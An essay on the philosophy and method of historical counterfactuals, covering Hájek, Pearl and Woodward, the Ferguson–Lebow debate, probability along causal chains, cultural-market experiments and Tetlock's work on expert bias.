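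Even remote alternatives can be useful. Rudolf Hess had almost no chance of success when he flew to Britain in 1941 to propose an arrangement against the Soviet Union. Historians can explain why by comparing his attempt with a possible anti-communist pact in 1936, which was perhaps slightly less remote. In *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals* (2013), Nolan gives eight reasons for historians to care about counterfactuals, and argues that four of them hold even if nobody can tell which counterfactuals are true.

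### Hájek's case against "most similar"

Hájek wants to abandon closest-world theories altogether, and he objects to both words in "most similar".

The word "most" causes trouble because it excludes all but the closest worlds. One example is the claim "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy." If Rome is easier for us to reach, the closest worlds may all be ones where we are in Rome, which makes the claim true. Nearly everyone Hájek asked called it false, because Baghdad isn't in Italy. A historian would make the same mistake by considering only the most limited version of Kennedy's air strike, the one closest to what happened, and concluding that the whole option was safe.

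Chance makes this worse. If a fair coin was never tossed, the claim that it would have landed heads if tossed isn't true, but any ordering that ranks worlds where it lands heads as closest to the actual world makes the claim true.

As for "similar", Hájek regards a typical counterfactual as a prediction from an imagined starting point. People who predict the actual future don't assume that it will resemble some other course of events as closely as possible, so he sees no reason to assume this about an imagined future. This seems right, and Lewis had already conceded much of the point by giving later resemblance so little weight.

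Lewis later had to allow for laws that involve chance, under which a string of lucky accidents could erase all trace of Nixon's act without breaking any law. He proposed that remarkable coincidences also make a world less close to ours. Hájek replies that this licenses the gambler's fallacy. If 20 heads in a row would be remarkable and 19 would not, then a coin that had landed heads 19 times would have to land tails next. Historians have a further reason to be wary, because a rule against remarkable coincidences would also have excluded the archduke's car stopping beside an assassin who thought his plot had failed.

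Hájek's replacement uses conditional chance, the chance of one thing given another:

- "If A had been true, C would have been true" is true when, at a time t shortly but not too shortly before A, the chance of C given A was 1.

In symbols, the condition is chₜ(C | A) = 1. For t, he suggests imagining a time when A had its best chance of happening. This might be the tensest moment of the Cold War during Nixon's presidency, so that Nixon doesn't have to press the button suddenly and without warning. Like Lewis's recipe, this keeps the actual past up to a point of departure. But it doesn't make the departure as late as possible, and it is closer to Levy's preference for antecedents that were likely beforehand.

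The condition is so strict that even "if the cup had been released, it would have fallen" is false, because there was a tiny chance that someone would catch it. Hájek accepts this and says that such claims are approximately true. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb avoids the problem by requiring only a very high chance. Hájek also allows claims of the form "if A had happened, C would have had probability p", which suit historians better. Nobody can show that an air strike by Kennedy would have been certain to lead to war, or certain not to, so on Hájek's account "it would have led to war" and "it would not have led to war" are both probably false. But a historian could still defend the claim that war would have had, for example, a 60 per cent probability.

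It is less clear where the 60 per cent would come from. Hájek's examples include a radioactive atom, for which physics supplies an exact law of decay, but no such law exists for Khrushchev's behaviour. Hájek's account clarifies what historians are trying to estimate, but they still have to find the evidence.

### Setting one variable

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed an approach that doesn't require ranking possible worlds. On their *interventionist* account, a researcher describes a situation with variables and equations, sets one variable from outside, and works out what changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each equation runs from causes to effects. Setting a variable therefore changes what depends on it but not its causes.

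A very simple model of 1914 might have these equations, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- D = S: the archduke dies if Princip gets a clear shot.
- V = D: Vienna attacks Serbia if the archduke dies.
- W = V × G: there is a general war if Vienna attacks and Germany supports it.

In fact S and G were both 1, so D, V and W were 1 as well. To find out what would have happened if the archduke had lived, we delete the equation for D and set D to 0. S is still 1, because an intervention on D does not alter the past. V and W become 0, so there is no war.

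People who hold the dry-kindling view would write a different equation for Vienna. In theirs, V is 1 if the archduke dies or some other provocation occurs, and they think another provocation was bound to come. In their model, setting D to 0 therefore only delays the war. Both sides make the same change to history but disagree about an equation, so measuring the distance between worlds would not have helped them.

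But the equations are claims about what would happen under various conditions, so they need to be justified too. The variables also have to be precise enough. If Princip had missed the archduke and killed Sophie, D would be 0, but Vienna would still have had a serious grievance, which this model has no variable for.

The interventionist account supports changing one cause at a time, but it doesn't require the change to be small or one that anybody could have made. Making Russia a democracy can be a single intervention, just like moving a bullet a few millimetres. The important difference is whether the other equations still hold afterwards. They probably would after the bullet moved, but equations that describe the tsar's empire would be little use for predicting how a democratic Russia would behave.

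## Should historians consider only what people at the time considered?

The British historian Niall Ferguson proposed a rule for choosing which changes to imagine, a choice that possible worlds and causal equations leave open. In *Virtual History* (1997), he introduces nine essays on questions such as what would have happened if Britain had stayed out of the First World War or if John F. Kennedy had lived. He argues that historians should treat an alternative as plausible only if they can show, from evidence of the time, that contemporaries considered it. He adds that somebody must have recorded the thought and that the record must have survived.

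If historians consider only what people at the time considered, they can ask what would have happened if Kennedy had ordered an air strike on Cuba, because his advisers argued over it for days and he secretly taped many of the meetings. They could not consider a joint American and Soviet occupation of the island without a document from the time proposing it.

### Why a historian might want the rule

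The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce objected that there is no limit to the number of alternatives a historian could consider. Ferguson answers that most of them aren't worth considering, such as what would have happened in 1848 if everyone in Paris had sprouted wings. Discarding the absurd ones still leaves far too many, and historians disagree about what is plausible. The rule that they consider only what people at the time considered gives them something they can check in an archive. It also makes counterfactuals of convenience harder to construct, because a writer with a thesis to defend can't start from an option that nobody had thought of.

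Ferguson's other reason is that people in the past did not have hindsight. They faced several possible futures and acted on their expectations about all of them. He says that what happened was often not what most informed people had expected. A government that prepared for an attack that never came looks foolish unless the historian knows that ministers had good reason to fear one. Even historians who refuse to ask what would have happened have to report such expectations, because they are facts about the past.

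This doesn't justify Ferguson's further claim that historians must give equal weight to every possibility that contemporaries considered. A cabinet may debate one option for three days and dismiss another in a sentence. Levy more sensibly treats a counterfactual decision as a smaller change to history the closer leaders came to making it.

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked Ferguson's rule for a different reason. In a 2005 blog post, *Potential outcomes, causal inference, and virtual history*, he wrote that he saw it as a potentially rigorous extension of Donald Rubin's model, a standard approach to causal inference. In the Rubin model, each patient has one potential outcome with a drug and another without it, and the drug's effect is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so researchers estimate the missing one from other patients. Gelman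 thought Ferguson's rule could be rigorous because historians have to examine the records to find out which alternatives were realistic.

The analogy supports only part of the rule. Rubin's model requires that the patient could have gone without the drug, whether or not anybody thought about it. In the best trials, researchers assign the drug at random. The nearest historical equivalent is an accident. Jones and Olken, for example, relied on the role of luck in assassination attempts to compare those that succeeded with those that failed. Critics accuse Ferguson of leaving out accidents more often than anything else.

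### Lebow's objections

Lebow reviewed *Virtual History* together with *The Pity of War*, Ferguson's 1998 book on the First World War. He thought the rule would put counterfactual research in "a straitjacket".

He objects that the rule favours elites, who leave written records. If medieval villagers discussed refusing to pay their rents and then paid, their discussion has probably left no trace. This is less of a problem for recent history, because trade unions and strike committees also keep minutes. *Different corners* (Darlington, 2014), a letter by a professor of employment relations, defends a version of the rule that isn't limited to leaders.

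The rule also favours deliberate decisions, since an officer who panics and orders his men to fire hasn't considered a list of options first. And it favours governments under which people felt safe writing down their thoughts. Officials under Stalin had good reason not to record that they had considered opposing him. Historians who followed the rule would find many alternatives in democracies and few in dictatorships, and might wrongly conclude that dictatorships had fewer.

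Lebow's most serious objection is that the rule excludes accidents, illness, weather, impulse and coincidence. In one of his examples, the duke of Alba, who commanded the Spanish army against the Dutch rebels, fell ill in 1572, and his inexperienced son took over the siege of Haarlem. The son rejected the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the rebellion. According to Lebow, Ferguson's rule would forbid historians to imagine the duke in good health, Hitler dying in the 1930 traffic accident or Franz Ferdinand's car keeping to its route. It would also exclude every miracle-world counterfactual, though that matters less, since Ferguson was trying to identify plausible pasts.

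Lebow somewhat overstates the point about accidents. Ferguson writes of *outcomes* that people thought about, as well as choices. On this reading, historians may remove an accident that did happen, because people had expected things to go normally. Officials in Sarajevo had planned a route, and everybody outside the conspiracy presumably expected the archduke to go home alive. *Virtual History* itself has a chapter in which Kennedy survives. Even a failure caused by bad weather can qualify if people had considered failure, as General Eisenhower did before the Normandy landings of June 1944, when he wrote a note accepting the blame in case they failed.

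The rule still excludes accidents that nearly happened but that nobody foresaw, such as Hitler dying in a car crash. Lebow is right to object to this, because it makes little sense to let historians imagine that a fatal bullet missed but not that a near-fatal crash killed someone.

This exclusion is especially odd in an introduction subtitled "Towards a 'chaotic' theory of the past". Shortly before the book appeared, the journalist Sian Griffiths interviewed Ferguson and reported his enthusiasm for the butterfly effect, the idea that the flap of a wing might determine whether a hurricane hits southern England a week later. If tiny, unnoticed events can change history, a historian who considers only what people noticed will miss many of the moments when it could have gone differently.

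### What if nobody wrote it down?

Levy objected in a footnote that the demand for a surviving record was too restrictive, because people don't write everything down and some records are lost. Ferguson answered him in *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"* (2017), by Elman, Ferguson and Mueller. He admitted that the rule excludes some alternatives, but asked how historians could find out what people had contemplated other than by guessing.

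Colin Elman, the political scientist who introduced the forum, thought Levy and Ferguson might be closer than they realized. Levy wanted to admit interviews with first-hand observers, and Ferguson had already allowed records other than paper. Historians can also infer thoughts from actions and objects. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, whom Ferguson quotes in support of his rule, was also an archaeologist of Roman Britain and treated things people had made or used as evidence of their thoughts. A blocked gate in a Roman fort may show that the garrison expected an attack from that side, even if nobody wrote about it.

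But the question about the séance concerns only how historians know what people considered, not why an alternative must have been considered at all. If a memo burns in an archive fire, historians lose their evidence that somebody thought of an option, but the option was no less available when the memo was written. Paul Schroeder wanted historians to study both the possibilities that contemporaries saw and those they missed. In his 2017 reply, Ferguson doesn't address that proposal or Lebow's objection about accidents, though he does say, in answer to Richard Evans, that the weather doomed the Spanish Armada and helped the Normandy landings.

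### A larger German army

In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson argues that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War. German generals feared that France and Russia were overtaking them, and resolved to fight while they could still win. Ferguson thinks a larger army would have made Germany more restrained. Erich Ludendorff, an officer on the general staff, had proposed adding 300,000 men, and Ferguson argues that the government could have paid for them by introducing new taxes or selling treasury bills to the central bank. But, as Lebow points out, Ferguson himself calls higher military spending in 1913 "politically impossible".

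Lebow says that this counterfactual breaks Ferguson's own rule, because the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, never seriously considered the plan. Whether it does depends on whose thoughts count. Ludendorff was a contemporary who considered and proposed the plan, so the counterfactual passes the rule as written. The rule's main weakness is that it tests only whether somebody thought of an option, not whether anyone could have carried it out or was likely to. It would also admit the arrangement that Rudolf Hess flew to Britain to propose, which Nolan gives as an example of a remote possibility.

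The rule doesn't help with the consequent either. Lebow finds no grounds in the book to believe that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful. With more men, its leaders might have been surer of victory and keener to fight, and they would still have wanted to support Austria-Hungary. France and Russia could also have enlarged their armies. If each had added 150,000 men, together they would have matched the German increase, and the German generals would have been as worried as before.

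Ferguson's other main counterfactual, that Britain stood aside in August 1914, has a much better antecedent. Much of the British cabinet opposed intervention until the last days, and two ministers resigned over the decision to fight. The documents show that neutrality was a real option that Britain came close to choosing. Ferguson concluded from this that a victorious Germany could have turned the continent into something not wholly unlike the European Union. Lebow calls the suggestion "outlandish". Germany would have had to defeat both France and Russia, run Europe in a way that benefited its neighbours, make no further conquests and become a liberal state, and Lebow finds no argument for these steps.

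Ferguson also suggests that Ludendorff might have obtained a negotiated peace in April 1918, after his spring offensive had stalled, by offering to give up Belgium. Lebow replies that Ludendorff doesn't seem to have thought of this. If Lebow is right, the scenario breaks the rule more clearly than the army plan does. But it is still useful, because we could learn a good deal about how Ludendorff understood the war by asking why he didn't think of it.

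### Evans and Tucker

Richard Evans made Ferguson a main target of his book *Altered Pasts*. Times Higher Education's review, also titled *Altered Pasts*, reports that Evans thinks many "what if" histories are really "if only" histories, and sometimes wishful thinking. The Irish Times' *A strange sense of history* reports that he also suspects right-wing historians, including Ferguson, of a hidden political purpose.

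Ferguson had anticipated the charge. He told Griffiths that people would read his chapter on 1914 as a comment on European politics, since they knew he was sceptical of the Maastricht treaty, but that he hadn't approached it that way. In the same interview he asked whether Britain wouldn't have done better to stay out of the war and keep its strength, given that Germany dominated Europe in 1997 anyway. Evans's suspicion is therefore understandable. Ferguson's rule only partly protects against wishful thinking, because it stops a writer from inventing a convenient starting point but still lets them choose among many recorded options and imagine an agreeable result.

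Evans also argues that small events have large effects only when larger factors are at work too, and that writers of counterfactuals exaggerate these effects by leaving out the context. In the forum, Ferguson replied that historians too readily assume that great events had many causes, any of which would have been enough. He also pointed out, correctly, that Evans uses counterfactuals himself. In *Altered Pasts*, Evans says that Hitler's death in the bomb plot of 20 July 1944 would probably have led to civil war, and in an earlier book he suggested that it might have shortened the war by some months and saved millions of lives. But Evans's point about context is a good criticism of the German army argument, which ignores how France and Russia would have reacted.

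The philosopher Aviezer Tucker makes a more general criticism. As *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* summarizes it, historians may use counterfactuals to work out what caused what, but should remove them once the interpretation is complete. This rule seems right for the afterword to *Virtual History*, which joins the nine what-ifs into one continuous alternative history from 1646 to 1996, but it is wrong for options that people really debated. For example, a history of August 1914 without the option of British neutrality would omit what the cabinet was arguing about.

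### Separate tests for decisions and accidents

The rule works best for decisions, because people can't deliberately choose an option that has never occurred to them. A historian who imagines them choosing it needs an enabling counterfactual in which somebody suggests it. If the sources show that they were already discussing the option, the historian doesn't need this extra change.

Sources that show people considered an option often also show why they rejected it, and those reasons are better evidence of whether it was feasible than the fact that they discussed it. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, hoping that Britain and France would stay neutral, wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Germany's most senior leaders did consider the option, but the record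 of their discussion is a good reason to doubt that it was practicable. A historian can then check Moltke's answer against the railway plans.

A narrower rule for decisions would require a historian to show that the people with the power to choose an option had considered it, or to explain how it would have come to their attention. The historian would also have to show that they could have carried it out and might have had reason to. British neutrality meets these conditions, but Ludendorff's 300,000 men do not. Where people were afraid to write things down, a lack of documents shouldn't count as evidence that they had no alternative.

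Accidents need a different test, because they can happen whether or not anyone has thought of them. Ferguson quotes the medieval historian Marc Bloch, who described how historians imagine themselves just before an event to judge how likely it was. They can do this even if nobody at the time did. Weather records can show how likely a storm was, and a police report can show how close a car crash came to killing its passengers.

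What people had considered matters again when they react to the accident. Historians who suppose that Franz Ferdinand survived will want to know what Vienna would have done about Serbia that summer. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had urged war with Serbia for years, and the archduke had resisted him. A foreign ministry memorandum dated 24 June 1914, four days before the murder, recommended a diplomatic campaign in the Balkans instead. This is good evidence that Vienna had an alternative to war in June, but it doesn't show how long Vienna would have kept to that policy.

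## Do small changes to history fade or grow?

If Franz Ferdinand had survived and Vienna had kept to diplomacy through the summer of 1914, another crisis in 1915 could still have led to much the same war. That crisis would be a *second-order counterfactual*, a later development in the altered history. It is awkward for the historian because it returns events to roughly their actual course.

The Spanish Armada shows how much such developments can undo. In 1588 Philip II of Spain sent a fleet to invade England, and English ships and bad weather defeated it. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, whose argument Lebow summarizes, think the invasion came close to succeeding. Better communication, different decisions by local commanders or more favorable weather might have let the Spaniards land an army, which would almost certainly have conquered the country. But Philip II died in 1598,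 and his far less capable successor, Philip III, would have struggled to hold together an empire that was already too large. Martin and Parker believe the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon.

So even the effects of conquering a kingdom might have faded. Yet Parker also suggests that the Armada's defeat opened North America to settlers from northern Europe and made the founding of the United States possible. If he is right about both, a Spanish victory would have had lasting effects even though England would have regained its independence, perhaps too late to found the same colonies. The conquerors would also have deposed Elizabeth I, and James VI of Scotland, who inherited her throne in 1603, might then never have done so. Lebow adds that even a brief occupation could have had lasting effects that Martin and Parker did not consider.

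The Armada may itself have resulted from something small, the duke of Alba's illness in 1572, which prolonged the Dutch revolt. Philip II and his nephew, the duke of Parma, convinced themselves that the Dutch were holding out only because England supported them, and decided to deal with England directly. On this account, Alba's illness led to the Armada and, if Parker is right, to the United States. But that sequence has many steps, any of which could have failed to happen.

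### The arithmetic of long chains

Lebow made up a far-fetched example to show how probability changes along a chain like this. Mozart died in 1791, aged 35. Suppose he had lived to 65 and developed a new "postclassicist" style, which other composers, writers and artists took up. Romanticism would have remained limited, the political ideas of the Enlightenment would have stayed influential, and nationalism would have been milder. Germany and Austria-Hungary would then have developed differently, and the world wars and the Holocaust would not have happened.

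Lebow counts at least five steps: Mozart survives, he invents the style, others imitate it, romanticism becomes less influential, and the change in the arts affects politics. If each step has a 50% chance, the probability of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The last step includes several others, such as Germany being satisfied with its place in Europe. With eight steps, the probability is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004 (Lebow prints 0.003).

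In general, if the steps S₁ to Sₙ are supposed to follow from an antecedent A, then

P(S₁ and … and Sₙ | A) = P(S₁ | A) × P(S₂ | A, S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | A, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Lebow's 0.03 includes Mozart's survival, so it is the probability, beforehand, of the whole story. Someone who asks what would have happened *if* Mozart had lived has already supposed that step and needs only the other four, which gives 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

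The probability of a chain of steps depends on how likely each step is given the earlier ones. Estimating each step by itself and multiplying the results gives too low a figure when the steps support one another. If the imitation of Mozart's style and the decline of romanticism each have an even chance, considered separately, multiplying gives 25 per cent. But if romanticism declines in nine out of ten of the histories where artists imitate Mozart, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. If young composers instead tend to rebel against whatever style is dominant, the success of one step makes a later one less likely, and multiplying the separate estimates gives too high a figure.

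Chains in serious historical writing are usually shorter, but they have the same problem. The classicist Victor Davis Hanson traces the dominance of Western civilization to the battle of Salamis, and Reiss sets out Hanson's argument in three steps. Without Themistocles, the Athenian leader who tricked the Persian fleet into the narrow straits, the Greeks would have lost the battle. If Athens had not led the allies and fought at sea off Salamis, the Greeks would have lost the war. If they had lost the war, Persia would have absorbed Greek civilization or changed it almost beyond recognition. If each step is 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole argument is 73 per cent likely, and at 70 per cent each it is 34 per cent likely.

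The first two steps also don't quite fit together. The first ends with a Greek defeat at Salamis, while the second begins with no battle there. Hanson partly closes this gap by arguing that the Greeks could not have won on land in either case. His last step, that the Persians would have suppressed political freedom, seems the weakest, because Herodotus reports that a Persian general set up democracies in the Greek cities of Ionia in 492 BCE.

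### Unlikely paths and open outcomes

The figure of 0.4 per cent covers only one route to a world without the world wars, so it doesn't show that the wars were almost bound to happen, whatever became of Mozart. If there were a hundred mutually exclusive routes, each as likely as this one, the chance of avoiding the wars would be about 40 per cent.

The actual assassination of the archduke on 28 June 1914 also depended on a long chain of events. The bomb had to miss, the archduke had to carry on with his visit, his driver had to take the wrong turn, the car had to stop beside Princip, and Princip had to hit him. If each step had an even chance, the whole sequence had a probability of about 3 per cent too. A low probability therefore doesn't show that a course of events could not have happened. Lebow warns of this "conservative bias" in statistical reasoning, which counts against any particular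 alternative without showing that the actual outcome was inevitable.

This is why Lebow asks writers to say how broad their claim is. A postclassicist Europe without world wars is a very specific outcome. A Europe with weaker nationalism is a much broader one, which includes worlds where nobody imitated Mozart and nationalism weakened for other reasons. It is nearly certain that the world would have differed from ours in some way, since thirty more years of Mozart's music would be enough. So a small change can be almost certain to alter the future but very unlikely to produce the future the writer has in mind.

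### How a small change can grow

Mathematicians have found simple systems in which tiny differences grow. One such system starts with a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. If two starting numbers differ by a millionth, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, on average. Twenty doublings multiply the gap by about a million, so the two sequences soon become unrelated. This is *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, better known as the butterfly effect.

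Lebow thinks much of the social world behaves similarly, because causes interact instead of just adding up. He began teaching in 1965, and his senior colleagues did not foresee the upheaval about to begin. The post-war boom, cars and rising college enrolments had created a youth culture. The contraceptive pill, the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War then arrived close together and made that culture defiant. Lebow argues that the timing mattered as well as the causes. His argument is plausible, but nobody has an equation that describes the 1960s, so the mathematics shows only that small differences *can* grow this way. Even in the mathematical example, some things don't depend on the starting point. Both sequences stay between 0 and 1, and over a long enough run they almost always spend the same share of the time in each part of that range.

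Fearon compared history with a *cellular automaton*, a set of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. In a row of black and white cells, one possible rule gives each cell the majority colour among itself and the two cells beside it. If one cell in the middle of a black block is changed to white, it turns black again at the next step and the change has no further effect. Under another rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of the two cells beside it was black, and otherwise becomes white. Changing one cell under this rule means that seven steps later eight cells differ from what they would have been, some of them seven places away, and on an endless row the effect never dies out. Historians don't know which rule history resembles, which helps to explain why Fearon wanted antecedent and consequent close together.

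Small changes can also last because later events build on them, which is called *path dependence*. Lebow borrows an example from the systems theorist Magoroh Maruyama, in which a city stands at a certain spot on the American plains because the first settler woke there on an especially beautiful morning and decided to stay. Other people came because somebody was already there. A century later, researchers trying to explain the city's location would have no way to learn about the weather that morning. But if the morning had been wet, there would probably still have been a city somewhere in the region.

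### How it can fade

When Lebow told colleagues that the First World War might not have happened if Franz Ferdinand had lived, they often replied that some other chain of events would have led to war. They said the Soviet Union had to give way in the missile crisis because it was so much weaker. When he imagined a twentieth century in which authoritarian states competed successfully with democratic capitalism, they answered that efficient institutions win in the end, as in natural selection. In each case they claimed that steady pressure would have pushed history back towards its actual course.

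We can put the argument about 1914 into numbers. If n independent events each have probability p of causing an outcome, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that Europe was going to face ten provocations between 1914 and 1924, including the murder at Sarajevo, each with a 20 per cent chance of starting a general war. The chance of war is then 89 per cent. Without Sarajevo there are nine provocations, and the chance is 87 per cent. On these assumptions, the murder could have caused the war that happened while barely changing the chance that Europe would have one.

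This argument depends on the routes to war being independent. If Lebow is right that Germany would have had to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, all the later provocations would have become less dangerous together, and avoiding war over the first few would have mattered a great deal.

He also argues that if great events were inevitable, the steps leading to them should not look so accidental. He and Richard Herrmann interviewed American, Soviet and European officials who helped end the Cold War. Almost all of them thought it had to end when and how it did, but they also said that crucial developments, such as German unification, could easily have gone differently without their skill and personal relationships. They struggled to reconcile the two beliefs. An outcome with many possible routes can be nearly certain even when each route depends on luck, which is a good general defense of inevitability.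 It doesn't help these officials, though, because a different route would have ended the Cold War at a different time or in a different way.

Lebow's stronger argument is that pressures powerful enough to make an outcome inevitable should have been visible beforehand. But hardly anyone predicted the start or the end of the Cold War. Claims that history would have returned to its course are also easy to invent afterwards. In one survey, the scholars most attached to general theories were the most willing to make such claims.

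Discoveries and inventions provide better evidence of convergence, because rivals sometimes leave dated records. Wallace arrived at natural selection without Darwin, and Smoluchowski explained Brownian motion a year after Einstein. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office. The world would have had telephones without Bell, though perhaps not the Bell company, which dominated American telephony for a century.

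### Assassins who missed

Most examples of small changes growing or fading were chosen because they were striking. Jones and Olken (2009) avoid this problem in *Hit or Miss?*. They collected 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004, and compared the 59 that succeeded with serious attempts that failed.

Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt on one. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect. They conclude that small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history. For autocracies, it is hard to dismiss their evidence that a slight shift in a bullet's path can alter a country's form of government.

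The same figure is also consistent with many changes fading. If the deaths always worked in the same direction, a gap of 13 points means that about seven in eight of them made no difference to whether the country became more democratic. Part of the gap may also come from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives one may crack down. The study provides little evidence about Sarajevo in particular, because Franz Ferdinand was an heir and not a national leader, so his murder isn't in the data.

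### Running the same history eight times

Although nobody can rerun a war, researchers can run a small market several times from the same starting point. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some people to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero, so any differences between the worlds came from who happened to arrive and what they chose.

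In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that people in the eight worlds had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the song that was then most popular, and a 7 per cent chance of listening to an average song. In the second experiment, the most popular songs were at the top of the page, and the chances were almost 50 per cent for the most popular song and about 5 per cent for an average one.

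The same song could be a hit in one world and a failure in another. The best songs, as judged by the group that saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Success also became more unequal when people could see the counts. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that all songs do equally well and 1 is the greatest possible inequality, the eight worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Luck strongly affected which songs became hits, even though the layout of the page reliably determined how big the hits were.

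A third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older people, produced about as much inequality as the second, but its worlds differed less from one another. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because each participant listened to twice as many songs, so good ones were less likely to go unnoticed.

In another study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, which had 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

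Van de Rijt, in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), argues that recovery is the usual result. He reanalysed earlier experiments in which people were first shown information heavily favouring worse options, and found that the better options gained popularity in every experiment. He then ran a new experiment with enough choices for each trial to settle, and the better option won every time. The music worlds might therefore have become more alike if they had run for longer. Salganik and Watts doubt this because their measures had levelled off before the experiments ended.

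The two results are compatible if there is a threshold. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose the better of two songs without knowing which was more popular. If seeing the worse song ahead reduces that share to 55 per cent, most newcomers still choose the better song, and it catches up. If the share falls to 45 per cent, the worse song stays ahead. The experiments in *The marginal majority effect* (2024) fit this pattern. Early leads lasted when the influence of a slight majority was stronger than the difference in quality, and faded when it was weaker.

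People often have no strong view on a new political issue, so the majority's opinion can easily outweigh their own. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments with ten parallel worlds each. They asked participants about up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and banning cryptocurrencies. In eight of each experiment's ten worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree.

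In the first experiment, this information more than doubled the average gap between the parties. But on 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats supported the statement more than Republicans did in some worlds and less in others. The later split between the parties correlated much more strongly with the opinions of the first ten people in that world (0.67) than with the split among people who had seen no information about the parties (0.18). A political scientist could have predicted that the parties would divide, but not which side each would take. Macy and colleagues had chosen issues on which people had few settled opinions, so the result applies much more to new controversies than to old ones such as taxation.

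These experiments are the nearest thing to rerunning history, and they show that identical starting conditions can lead to very different results. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertisers and critics, and this would help small differences grow. Losers in history also often disappear, whereas a losing song stayed on the list, where the next visitor could still discover it. A conquered state may have no government left to restore, and a bankrupt company can't stay open until customers change their minds.

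### Which outcomes fade and which grow

Whether a small change fades or grows depends first on how much detail the outcome includes. Some song will become a big hit after almost any small change, but the change will often affect which song it is. Similarly, an accident could have cost Bell his fortune much more easily than it could have prevented the invention of the telephone. Historians who disagree about whether a change would have faded may just be describing the outcome at different levels of detail.

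For outcomes described equally broadly, a small change is more likely to fade when several independent routes lead to the same result, the pressure towards it lasts, and the alternatives remain available. English independence after a Spanish conquest meets these conditions fairly well. The English would have gone on resenting foreign rule, and they could have rebelled in any year when Spain was weak. A small change is more likely to grow when an early lead attracts further support, one person holds a lot of power, or the change destroys something irreplaceable. The settlement of North America was partly a race for territory, so a twenty-year delay could have had permanent effects even if England had fully recovered.

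The same outcome can also move from one group to the other over time. Maruyama's settler could have walked on the next day without losing anything, but nobody could move the city a century later. In Macy's experiments, the participants who answered first had far more influence than later ones, although they had no more information or authority.

Even people who believe that Europe would have had a general war without the assassination should therefore expect Franz Ferdinand's survival to have had large effects. If they are right, the war might have come in 1916 or 1917, with different armies and different leaders in office. There is no particular reason to think that it would have brought down the tsar, or that a German government would have helped Lenin return to Russia, as Germany did in April 1917 because of the state of the war that spring.

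## Do experts judge counterfactuals evenly?

Experts on world politics tend to reject counterfactuals that threaten their theories and accept ones that protect them. Philip Tetlock, co-author of the six criteria, reported this in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). A *close-call counterfactual* is a claim that a slight change would have changed the course of history, for example that war would not have broken out in 1914 if Franz Ferdinand had survived. Someone who replies that the war would have come by 1917 anyway may have good evidence or may be protecting a theory.

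In his first study, Tetlock asked 94 specialists about their general views of world politics and about particular close calls. They tended to reject the close calls that conflicted with how they explained the past. For example, people who think nuclear weapons make governments cautious can use that to explain why the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. If a slightly different decision by Kennedy would have led to nuclear war, the peace was partly luck and their explanation is weaker. People who doubt that deterrence works can accept the same counterfactual without weakening their own view.

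In the second study, Tetlock asked specialists to predict political developments and went back to them when the results were known. Those whose predictions had failed tended to say that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. For instance, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup in August 1991, which collapsed within three days. A specialist who had expected the Communist Party to keep power could say that the Party would have done so if the plotters had been slightly more determined.

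Both tendencies were stronger in people with a high *need for closure*, a preference for firm, simple explanations over ambiguity. Psychologists measure it by asking people how strongly they agree with statements about themselves, for example that they dislike questions with many possible answers.

This pattern can be rational. Suppose a specialist has good grounds for a theory that gives some outcome a 95 per cent chance. If the outcome occurs, it was probably never close to failing, but if it doesn't, something unusual probably got in the way. So the specialist should expect few of the theory's correct predictions to have nearly failed, and many of its wrong ones to have nearly come true.

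But the specialist should also trust the theory less after a failure. Suppose the specialist was undecided between this theory and a rival that gave the outcome an even chance. If the outcome doesn't occur, the probability of the first theory should fall from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, because the failure was ten times as likely under the rival. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier statements implied they should. That is stronger evidence of bias than their fondness for near misses.

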